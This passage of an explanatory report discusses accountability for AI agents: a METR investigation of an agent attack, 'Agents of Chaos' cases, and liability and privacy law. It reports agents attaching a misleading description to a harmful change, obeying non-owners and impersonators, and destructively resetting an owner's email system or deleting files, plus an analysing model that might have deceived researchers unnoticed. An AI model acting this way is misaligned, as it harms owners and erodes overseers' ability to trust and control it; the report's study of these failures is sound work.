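Another weakness is that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of the material. The model made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had attached a misleading description to a harmful change, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied to the researchers, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed if it had.

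METR and OpenAI also agreed to limit the investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The researchers did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate, or how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions, but this was also out of scope. The report is therefore much more useful for understanding what the agents did than for judging how far OpenAI was at fault.

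### When an agent obeys someone other than its owner

All the agents in the July attack had the same owner. It is harder to decide who is responsible when an agent belongs to one person and acts on another's request. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe such cases in *Agents of Chaos*. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

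A researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its entire local email setup. Its owner, who had not agreed to this, lost a working email system, and the secret message was still on the email provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers of the software that gave the agent such wide control, or the company that trained the model. Better logs wouldn't settle this, because everyone already knew what had happened and who had asked for it.

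A written rule would have settled some of the question of who was accountable. If the rule says that only the owner may change the email setup, the software should refuse anyone else's request, and the remaining question is who was supposed to build that check. Without such a rule, the owner can reasonably say that nobody warned them, and the developers can say that the owner chose to let strangers talk to the agent.

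In another case, a researcher changed their display name to the owner's. The agent noticed the impersonation in a channel where it could see that the underlying account was different, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and deleted its own stored files at the researcher's request. A log that recorded only display names would have attributed the request to the owner. The study was designed to provoke failures in a small number of agents, so it shows that such disputes can arise but not how common they are.

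### Who may have to pay

No general law assigns responsibility for an agent's actions, so courts apply ordinary rules on negligence, contracts, products and data protection. People harmed by an agent will usually claim first against the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, as Moffatt did. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it.

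For the login page, the most useful European law may be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Customers can claim compensation if the company broke its duty to keep their data secure and they suffered damage as a result. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, a customer can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. The customer therefore doesn't have to know which agent failed, but the company does if it wants a supplier to contribute. This gives causal attribution and good records a direct financial value.

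The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a developer may be liable as a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A leak of customer data wouldn't qualify on its own, so the directive probably wouldn't help the customers in the login case much.

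Tool providers can face claims as well. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had screened applicants on employers' behalf. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable. In the login case, a supplier that ran the file store might be held responsible for a flaw in its access checks, but probably not for storing the number it received.

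Dana, the user, is the weakest candidate for accountability here, because Dana asked for an ordinary login page and an employer normally answers for what its employees do at work. A user who told an agent to defraud pensioners would be a much stronger candidate, so the record should preserve the user's original request.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring. Deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system must let those people intervene or stop it. Providers and deployers will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

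Breaking the Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't create a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025. Companies that connect their agents would benefit from a contract that states who owns each agent, who keeps which logs, how quickly each side must answer a request to identify an agent, and who pays for which kind of failure.

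### What traceability costs the people behind the agents

A record that leads to an accountable person also shows what that person has been doing. The token for the login page contained Dana's email address. If the research agent presented it to every outside website, each site's operator would learn that Dana worked at the company and what she was researching. Over a year, such records could show that an employee had asked an agent about an illness or a new job.

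The company can avoid much of this by giving outside services a random identifier for each job and keeping the list that links it to Dana. A harmed service can report the identifier, and the company can look up the person. The list is still personal data under the GDPR, so the company has to limit who can open it and how long it keeps the entries.

Vendor searches reveal even less in normal use, because agents don't have to identify their owners to anyone until an authority makes a request. But the searches work only if vendors keep searchable records of what people's agents read, at least for a while. Wrong matches also reduce privacy, since the reviewer in the earlier example would have to look into about 150 accounts whose owners had nothing to do with the harm.

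A government could also misuse the method by putting a marker on a dissident's website and asking vendors whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose restricting searches to authorised parties, logging every request and having the vendor review matches before acting. These safeguards should deter casual misuse, but they offer little protection against a state that can compel the vendor to cooperate.

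How much identification is justified depends on what an agent can do. Reading public web pages seldom harms anyone, and a record of which pages an agent has read can reveal a great deal about a person. A website therefore usually needs to know only that an identifiable organisation is responsible for the agent. An agent that transfers money or changes a security setting can harm people who never agreed to deal with it. Its operator should be able to trace each such action to a named person and disclose the name if a court requires it.
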